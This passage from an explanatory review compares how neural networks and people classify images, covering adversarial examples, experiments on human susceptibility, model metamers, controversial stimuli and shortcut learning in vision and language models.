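Three directions with variances of 1 each give 3² ÷ 3 = 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 12² ÷ 102, or about 1.4, because nearly all the variation is along one direction. A second measure compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest. In a set with many dimensions, these two distances are almost the same. For very high-dimensional sets, this measure gives only a lower bound on the number of dimensions.

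CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so no set of them can have more than 3,072 dimensions. For an ordinary network, the results were:

| | Photographs of one class | Images the network accepts as that class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 |

The paper's opening figure compares 3,060 with about 20 for CIFAR-10. These numbers come from two different measures, but the gap is very large on either one. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even for a description made of random letters.

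The step from dimension to closeness is easiest to picture in a room. A sheet stretched across the room will usually pass closer to a fly than a wire will, and a block of foam that nearly fills the room will be closer still. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise for an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. If R is its typical radius, the average squared distance from a random image is roughly

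(D − d) ÷ 6 + (√(d ÷ 6) − R)²

where the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d ÷ 6). Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With 20 dimensions, the first term is about 509, nearly as much as the 512 between two random images. With 3,060 dimensions it is only 2.

A set with many dimensions can still be small, and therefore far from most points. By the same formula, an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would have an average squared distance of about 468. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii that gave the ellipsoid roughly the volume they had estimated for the network's set, and the distance fell to about 50. That is still much further than an attack can reach, since changing every value by 8/255 produces a squared distance of only about 3. The model shows why a large,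 high-dimensional set tends to be close to everything, but not why it should be as close as real adversarial examples are.

### The test on 18 networks

If the explanation is right, networks that resist attacks better should accept lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should be further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues checked both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%, and both held. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio fell to about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate to about 150. The average squared distance from random noise rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones.

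The two results are partly dependent. If a tiny adjustment is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the resulting images are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction, so a short distance leads almost automatically to a high participation ratio. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Adversarial training makes a network keep its answer throughout a small region around each training image, and this could be what lowers the dimension. A stronger test would be to reduce the dimension directly and measure whether robust accuracy rises.

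Most images from these sets looked like noise to people, even for robust networks. A few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The network's side of the comparison includes every image it would call a cat, whereas the human side includes only natural photographs. People recognise cats in many other images, such as line drawings, silhouettes and the cat covered in elephant skin. They still see a cat when faint noise changes every pixel of a photograph. The full set of images that people would call a cat must be much larger than the set of cat photographs, and this study did not measure it. Restricting the network to natural photographs would be just as one-sided in the other direction, because the network labels about 95% of them correctly, so the photographs it calls cats would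 have nearly the same dimension as those people call cats.

A fairer experiment would start from the same noise for both and let people's answers guide the changes until they were confident they saw a cat. It would probably still show a large difference, because people do not confidently see cats in images that look like pure noise. But the ratio of 3,060 to 10 does not measure that difference.

The answers available to a network also matter. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that classifiers learn to distinguish classes of objects from one another, but not necessarily from images that contain no object. The CIFAR-10 networks cannot answer "none of these". They differ from people in giving confident answers to noise, but their training never covered that case. This gap in training does not explain mistakes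 on an altered photograph of a dog, which still shows one of the ten classes and which people would still call a dog.

### Where robust accuracy stands

Adversarial training is still the main defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with the same set of attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each of three collections. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

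| | Largest change allowed | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All three leading models date from 2024, the year of the newest entries in Bunzel's comparison. Differences in architecture account for part of the gap in ordinary accuracy. Defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. We would expect such a loss if Ilyas and colleagues are right, because a network that stops using non-robust features gives up information that helps with ordinary photographs.

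A perfect score on attacked images may not be the right goal. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips. In a small study, they found that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, because around a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels. If that estimate is right, the best network is about 15 points below people on this test, though it is 25 points below a perfect score.

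## Are people misled too, and do networks trained to resist see as people do?

Changes designed to mislead networks also influence people, but only slightly. With the smallest changes researchers have tested on people, participants picked the answer favoured by the change in 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network given the same kind of choice picked it 85% of the time. Adversarial training brings networks closer to people on several tests, but these networks still classify unusual pictures differently from people, and making them even more robust does not seem to help.

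### Brief viewing

Nobody can attack a brain the way they would attack a network, because they cannot calculate how each colour value affects the brain's answer. But images that mislead several networks often mislead others too, so they might also mislead people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to mislead ten CNNs at once. They gave the networks a filter that imitates the eye's blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, so that the changes would not depend on detail people cannot see.

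The 38 participants had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise. Pixel values were changed by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still named the right object.

Any visible noise might cause errors in such a short time, so the researchers also tested each change upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same but stopped it from lining up with the object. The original changes succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make the images, whereas the upside-down versions altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

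People made more errors when the change was the right way up. A later paper by an overlapping team, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the change the right way up in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for every pair of classes they worked on.

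In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, participants saw an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and had to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the targeted class more often than chance. Poor picture quality cannot explain this, since it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

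Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with more time resist these images. The brain's feedback connections, which brief viewing largely prevents from acting, may correct the error. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable with unlimited time, but to different changes to the image, which an attack designed on networks without feedback would not find. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

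### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, mostly used a different kind of image, called "fooling images", which are patterns that seem meaningless to people but that a network confidently classifies as an object. In most experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the label. They reported how many participants matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant matched the machine.

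| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Machine's label among 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Matching a label to one of eight noise-like images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

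People and machines look much more alike in the first column of figures than in the second. In the tasks with 48 labels, participants counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on at least two of the 48 pictures, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. All 335 real participants matched the machine on fewer than half of the pictures.

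Still, 10% is about five times what guessing would give. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features, such as a colour or a curve, that fit the machine's label but also fit many others. One image, which the network labelled a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve. They asked 100 people to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp for this image, and between four similarly selected labels for each of nine others. On average, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Another 100 people, who saw the same images with randomly chosen alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had been over 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

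Agreement also depended on the choice of picture. For each of the ten categories, a separate group had picked the fooling image that looked most like the category and the one that looked least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the network's confidence was equal for both. In another experiment, the researchers made their own images from random noise, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

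Neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is the "true" level of agreement, because Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, while random labels make it easy. Together, the two figures suggest that people often see something relevant to the network's label but not enough to identify the object. Images that mislead many networks are no more meaningful to people. For 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, people chose the networks' label less often than chance when the other options also fitted the picture.

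Fooling images contain no real object, so these results do not establish how people respond to slightly altered photographs. The evidence that people and networks share a sensitivity is stronger for such photographs, though the effect is small.

### Unhurried viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. Both showed the same obvious object, so the object itself could not determine which one they chose. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, each with nearly 400 people.

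In the first experiment, the researchers altered one picture of a cat to look more like a cat to the networks and another to look less like one. People had to pick the more catlike picture, but they might have preferred the sharper one. In the second, the researchers altered a picture towards a different class and compared it with a copy of the original that had the mirror image of the same change added. Both pictures then had the same amount of noise, but the noise may not have been equally visible.

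The third version dealt with both problems. One picture was altered towards, say, a cat and the other towards a truck. In some blocks of trials people chose the more catlike picture, and in others the more trucklike one. If they had been choosing the clearer picture, they would have chosen the same picture for both questions. The weakness of this version is that the questions are strange, because it is not obvious what it means for one of two omelettes to look more like a cat.

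In all three versions, people chose the picture that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first version and 5 to 7 in the others. The effect grew with the size of the change but was detectable even at 2 steps. At that size, people in the third version chose the favoured picture 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the changes. Inattentive participants would pull the human figure towards chance, 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

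Even this comparison overstates how much people are misled, because the experiment removed the evidence that people normally rely on. When participants classified single altered pictures, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. A change of that size can reverse a network's answer, but it sways people mainly when they are otherwise undecided.

The sensitivity does not seem to depend on a particular architecture. Changes made with a CNN biased people's choices to 51.5%, and those made with a transformer to 52.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When people chose directly between the two kinds of image, they more often picked those made with the transformer, whose changes followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both people and networks are sensitive to subtle patterns in natural images. This fits the idea that some of the patterns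 networks use are faint pieces of things that people can see.

### Steering people with robust networks

Even if adversarial examples made for an ordinary network barely affect people, those made for an adversarially trained network might affect them more, because that network has learned to ignore many of the patterns that people do not notice. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions.

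They measured the size of a change by squaring the change to each of the picture's 150,528 colour values, adding up the squares and taking the square root. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They estimated that random changes of up to 30 do not affect people's ability to recognise an object, and used 30 as their main limit. A change of 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps, much more than an attacker needs to mislead an ordinary network.

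The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect. With changes made using the most effective robust network, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, did not work.

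Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so these results do not depend on hurrying people. They also held for photographs from the internet and for pictures that began as pure noise, where the figure was 70%. But people needed changes about twice as large as a similar robust network did to be disrupted equally.

Whether these people were misled is debatable. The robust network had to add features that people recognise, and someone who sees parts of a crab in an altered photograph of a dog has some reason to answer "crab". The experiment is therefore better evidence that robust networks and people use some of the same features than that human vision is fragile. The method can also make pictures clearer. *L-WISE* (2024) describes using it to strengthen the features of the correct category, to help people learn to recognise difficult images.

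### Model metamers

An adversarial example looks the same to people as the original image, but a network responds to it differently. A model metamer is the opposite, an artificial image that produces almost the same activity in a network as a natural image does, even if the two look nothing alike to a person.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with noise and adjusted it until the activity at a chosen stage of a network matched the activity for a photograph, for example of a bear. The resulting image is called a metamer. All the later stages then match too, since they receive the same input, and the network also calls the new image a bear. If the network discards only the information that people discard when they recognise a bear, people should see a bear as well.

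When people chose among 16 categories, they easily recognised metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks, because these closely resembled the original photograph. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last. This happened in all ten networks of the first two experiments, including the two that then led a benchmark for predicting the activity of neurons, and also in networks trained without labels and networks that recognise spoken words. Training on stylized pictures, which greatly increases shape bias, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

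Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people in every visual network that Feather and colleagues tried, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. Even so, people recognised metamers from the networks' late stages much less often than natural photographs. Salvatore and colleagues similarly found that robust networks still accept many images that look like noise to people.

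More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that people recognised more easily. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.31, too weak to rule out chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people found the metamers of one much easier to recognise. Something about adversarial training seems to make metamers more recognisable, but robustness alone does not explain the effect.

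Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late metamers. They tended to recognise the ones that people found easiest. Much of the difference between a network and people is therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can test this because making a metamer for a person would require detailed access to their brain. Feather and colleagues reply that such peculiarities are not inevitable in a system that recognises things, because changes in training and design greatly reduced them in networks.

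Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found a similar problem by changing pictures as much as possible while keeping a network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while a second network's fell to 48.5% on the same pictures. Adversarial training did not prevent this. A pilot test with only five participants suggested that people also struggled with the pictures.

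### Controversial stimuli

Ordinary photographs are a poor way to find out which of two accurate networks is more like a person, because both networks usually give the same answer as the person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed building images on which the networks disagree. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and the other classifies it as a 3, a person's answer must differ from at least one of theirs, and nobody has to decide the correct answer in advance.

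Their program starts with noise and adjusts it to increase a score. If A should see class a and B should see class b, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a)

where p_A(a) is the probability that A gives to class a, and so on. Suppose A is 95% sure of a 7 and gives 2% to a 3, while B is 90% sure of a 3 and gives 5% to a 7. The four numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, so the score is 0.90. Taking the smallest number ensures that both networks have to be confident.

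Golan and colleagues compared nine models with 30 people on handwritten digits, and seven models with 60 people on CIFAR-10. Participants rated how likely each digit or object was to be present, so they could also answer that nothing was there. When two ordinary networks disagreed, people often saw neither class. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted the ratings better than the ordinary networks did. A network that had also learned which images are likely to occur did best overall, but it had no lead over the adversarially trained networks on the controversial images alone. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average did.

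On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best predictor was a version of VGG-16 without adversarial training. Someone who tested only on photographs would therefore have picked a different network as the most humanlike.

### Four robust networks against 60 people

Reznik and colleagues later used the method on four robust ImageNet classifiers, two CNNs and two transformers. In the earlier study, images that divided two robust networks were often unrecognisable to people, so Reznik and colleagues used an image generator whose pictures always contained something like an object. For each picture, they looked for generator settings that made one network confident of one class and another confident of a different class. They used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever and race car.

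This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes with no time limit, so every picture received ten answers. The table shows how often different sources matched an individual participant's answer.

| Source of the prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on pictures designed to divide them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures designed to divide the others | 64.6–72.0% |
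| 17 other robust networks, all pictures | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person, all pictures | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people, all pictures | 85.9% |

On the pictures designed to make each network disagree with another, a participant's answer matched the majority answer of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not too ambiguous to classify. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the four networks matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

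Much of the result in the first row, which seems the most damaging, follows from the design. The two networks always gave opposite answers, and people could choose only between those two answers. Every response therefore matched one network and not the other, so the networks' average agreement with people had to be 50%, whatever people saw. The four scores do average exactly 50.0%. Four nearly perfect models of human vision would have the same average on pictures that divided them.

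The design left open how the agreement would be divided among the four networks. If one network had classified the pictures as people do, it could have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulated participants that a humanlike network would have stood out in this way, but none of the four did. In the most lopsided of the six pairings, people sided with one network 57.9% of the time, which was not reliably different from an even split.

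The 17 uninvolved networks are more informative about robust networks in general, because the design did not fix their average. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another. They agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a common answer that differed from people's.

That gap may be smaller on other pictures. The researchers chose images on which robust networks disagreed, and the 17 networks tested were also robust networks trained for ImageNet, so they may have had trouble with the same images. Nobody searched for images on which people would disagree. A fairer comparison would include pictures on which people tend to disagree, but these are harder to find because a program cannot calculate how to change a picture to make two people disagree.

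The result is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' success in steering human judgement. Changing a picture of a dog so that people see a crab only requires a network to be sensitive to some of the features that make people see a crab. The controversial pictures test where a network's boundary between two classes lies, often using strange pictures with features of both. Adversarial training keeps a network's answer steady within a small distance of each training photograph but does not directly determine where the boundary lies further away.

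Among the 17 networks, agreement with people was not reliably related to accuracy under attack, accuracy on ordinary photographs or size. With so few networks, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but Feather and colleagues also found no clear link between robustness and human recognition in their larger set. Reznik and colleagues tested only robust networks, so their experiment cannot show whether adversarial training made these networks more like people than ordinary networks are.

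## What is a shortcut, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A shortcut is a decision rule that succeeds on test examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, but fails elsewhere, in cases where the intended rule would still work. Ordinary tests miss shortcuts because a cue that happened to go with the right answer in the training examples usually does so in the test examples too. People and animals also take shortcuts, but not always the same ones as networks. When researchers taught people and convolutional neural networks the same new categories, with an extra cue added to the pictures, the networks used every kind of cue, while most people ignored all but one kind.

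### Stars and moons

In their 2020 article on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted the category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

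Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The table compares five possible rules.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | Changed positions | Changed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
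| Count white pixels | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into nested sets. The last four rules fit the training pictures, but only the last three also pass a same-distribution test. Of those three, only the shape rule does what the researchers intended, and position and pixel count are shortcuts. An out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut relies on. For example, changing the sizes would not expose the position rule.

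Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the right rule. If the program were meant to sort pictures by where the object is, position would be the intended rule and shape the shortcut. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the purpose, which may be why researchers still have no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. The definitions in use all say that the feature is easy to learn and that the network wrongly relies on it.

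It is harder to show that a network relies on a misleading pattern than to show that the pattern exists in the data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a shortcut, which the network uses, from a spurious correlation, a misleading pattern in the data that the network may not use.

### The hospital in the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from the same two systems and on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking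 gives 1.

The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. The reason is probably that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861.

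A network could easily follow such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to identify the hospital system, it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. But the network didn't need the token, since most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify its source.

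This shows that the X-rays contained the cue, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two systems changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new X-rays from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
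| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks scored higher on the ordinary test when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia, but their scores on the Indiana X-rays did not rise in the same way. They must have been using the hospital to predict pneumonia. This may also have made them worse on the Indiana X-rays, but that is less certain because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

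The original network seems to have learned something about pneumonia and something about hospitals, and both helped it on the ordinary test. When tested only on Mount Sinai X-rays, where knowing the hospital system is no help, it had an AUC of 0.805. In Indiana, it did at least as well as the networks trained on a single system, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as having learned little about pneumonia, which seems too strong given these results.

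*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists similar cases elsewhere in medicine, in which networks relied on the make of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's ink marks on the skin, or chest drains in X-rays. The drains show why a test at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on the drain could do well at any hospital that uses this treatment. But it could miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet been treated, as Zech and colleagues point out.

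A network's output can also contain information about the hospital that isn't needed to detect disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment with UNI, a network for microscope images of tissue. Filtering most of the information about the hospital out of UNI's output lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

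### Sentences with the same words

Shortcuts in language can be easier to test because researchers can write sentences on which a suspected rule must fail. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They suspected that language models were using three rules that usually work, so they built a test called HANS around cases where those rules fail.

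| Suspected rule: accept the second sentence if | First sentence | Second sentence, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the first | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| it is an unbroken run of words from the first | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| it is a complete grammatical unit within the first | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

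They trained four models on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. One of them, BERT, was among the best language models at the time and scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the suspected rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong in every case where the subject and object had been swapped.

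People also find HANS harder than MNLI, so difficulty might have explained the models' low scores. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so they were probably not following the same rules as the models.

The training data contained few examples that could steer the models away from the word-overlap rule. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs fitted the rule and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not. A model could handle these with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever that pattern appeared.

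### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data and retrained the models. BERT now did very well on HANS, while its score on the MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Anyone comparing the two versions of BERT on MNLI alone would have thought them almost identical.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. More than one rule can fit the training data and pass the ordinary test, so networks that score equally well can behave differently under stress tests, which check how they handle particular changes in the input. This can happen even when the networks have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights.

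BERT's results can vary widely from one training run to the next. *UNMASK* (2026) tested BERT on the HANS cases where the suspected rules fail and averaged the results of three training runs. For the word-overlap rule, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The best of the corrective methods compared raised the average to 55.5%, but the standard deviation also rose, to 18.5 points. Three runs are too few to measure this variation precisely, but they show that a single trained network may not be typical of networks trained the same way.

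Training on examples that break a shortcut does not guarantee that a network learns the intended rule either. McCoy and colleagues repeated their experiment but left some sentence patterns out of the added pairs. BERT handled some of the missing patterns well. However, it got every case wrong in which a passive sentence did imply the second sentence, probably because the added pairs included many passive sentences with the answer "no". BERT may have replaced the old shortcut with a new one, answering "no" when the first sentence was passive.

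More recent language models can answer many MNLI questions without task-specific training, even when much of the content is missing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation* (2026) deleted all the nouns from the sentences and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, had task-specific training.

| | Accuracy, full sentences | Above-chance accuracy kept without nouns |
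|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% |

GPT-4o still got about 60% right, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. On ANLI, a collection that people wrote to mislead language models, all four systems kept only about a quarter of their above-chance accuracy. MNLI therefore seems to contain more clues that do not depend on the full meaning. A person who had only the verbs and a "not" could also make a reasonable guess, so using such clues is not always a mistake. But if a system can answer a question without the nouns, a right answer to the full version is weak evidence that it understood the sentences.

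### Why training finds shortcuts

A network learns a shortcut only if the data make one possible, for example through a difference in pneumonia rates, and the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues say that how easy a rule is to learn depends on the network's architecture, its training data, the measure of error and the method of adjusting the weights. For example, convolution makes it harder for a network to use position, so a CNN would not have learned the same shortcut for stars and moons. Once a simple cue is enough to get the labels right, using further evidence does little to lower the usual measure of error.

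In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed how small such a cue can be. They changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training photograph, using the same position and colour for all photographs of a class. They then trained six networks, including vision transformers, and tested them on unaltered photographs. The networks scored between 70% and 96% after ordinary training, but between 11% and 22% after training on the altered photographs, where guessing would give 10%.

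The pixel had not made the photographs harder to classify. A ResNet-18 trained on the original photographs correctly classified 99.5% of the altered training pictures. A rule based on the objects would therefore have fitted the altered training set almost perfectly, but training on that set did not produce one.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to how far the weights have to move. Training tends to settle on a solution close to the random starting weights. When ResNet-18 first reached 90% accuracy on the training pictures, its weights had changed much less if the pictures had the added pixel, so the pixel rule was closer to the starting weights.

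This cannot be the whole explanation, though. Wu and colleagues also started from a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify the original photographs. Its weights were already a good solution for the altered pictures, yet further training still led it to the pixel rule. Relying on the pixel may have reduced the remaining error faster than improving object recognition could.

Other researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, a preference for simple features even when more complex ones also predict the label. Which features count as simple depends on the system. One pixel among thousands is an easy cue for a CNN, but hardly anyone would notice it.

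### Rats and students

Animals also solve tasks in ways their trainers did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. This made the rats seem able to distinguish slightly different colours, even though they have poor colour vision. When the researchers controlled for smell, the apparent ability disappeared. The story illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence, because it rests on what a colleague told one of the authors in the early 1990s.

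Geirhos and colleagues compare networks that take shortcuts to students who memorize a chapter without understanding it. Such students may do well on a multiple-choice exam but fail an essay question that requires them to apply what they learned. If shortcuts are this common, taking them does not by itself distinguish networks from people. Geirhos and colleagues recommend crediting a network with a high-level ability only when a shortcut cannot explain the result, as psychologists do with animals.

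Rats may also recognise objects differently from people. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, Schnell trained 11 rats and 45 people to choose one of two artificial objects, then tested them on pictures of the objects with new sizes, positions, angles and lighting. The rats did better than chance on the new pictures, which might suggest that they recognised the objects much as people do.

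But rats and people mostly found different pairs hard. The correlation in difficulty was 0.18, though the data were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.60. Differences in brightness and individual pixels explained some of the rats' results. Rats also did better on pairs that the early layers of a CNN could separate, while people did better on pairs that required the later layers.

The two species did not perform equally well, however. The rats were right in 62% of the tests and people in 94%. Rats also see less sharply, so some of the difference may come from what they could see rather than how they used it.

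### A predictive pixel

Researchers can compare people and networks directly by planting a cue in new categories and checking whether each uses it. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, first tested this on networks alone. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 50,176 pixels and changed one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour depended on the class but varied slightly from picture to picture.

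Two CNNs were almost perfect on new pictures that contained the pixel for their class. When the pixel belonged to another class, the networks' accuracy was at or below chance, so they were using the pixel, not the object, to classify the pictures. Without any added pixel, one network was close to chance and the other was somewhat better.

Even a VGG-16 that had already learned to classify unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures with nearly 90% accuracy fell close to chance on them after further training on pictures with the pixel. Even when only 90% of the training pictures contained the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% after training on unaltered pictures.

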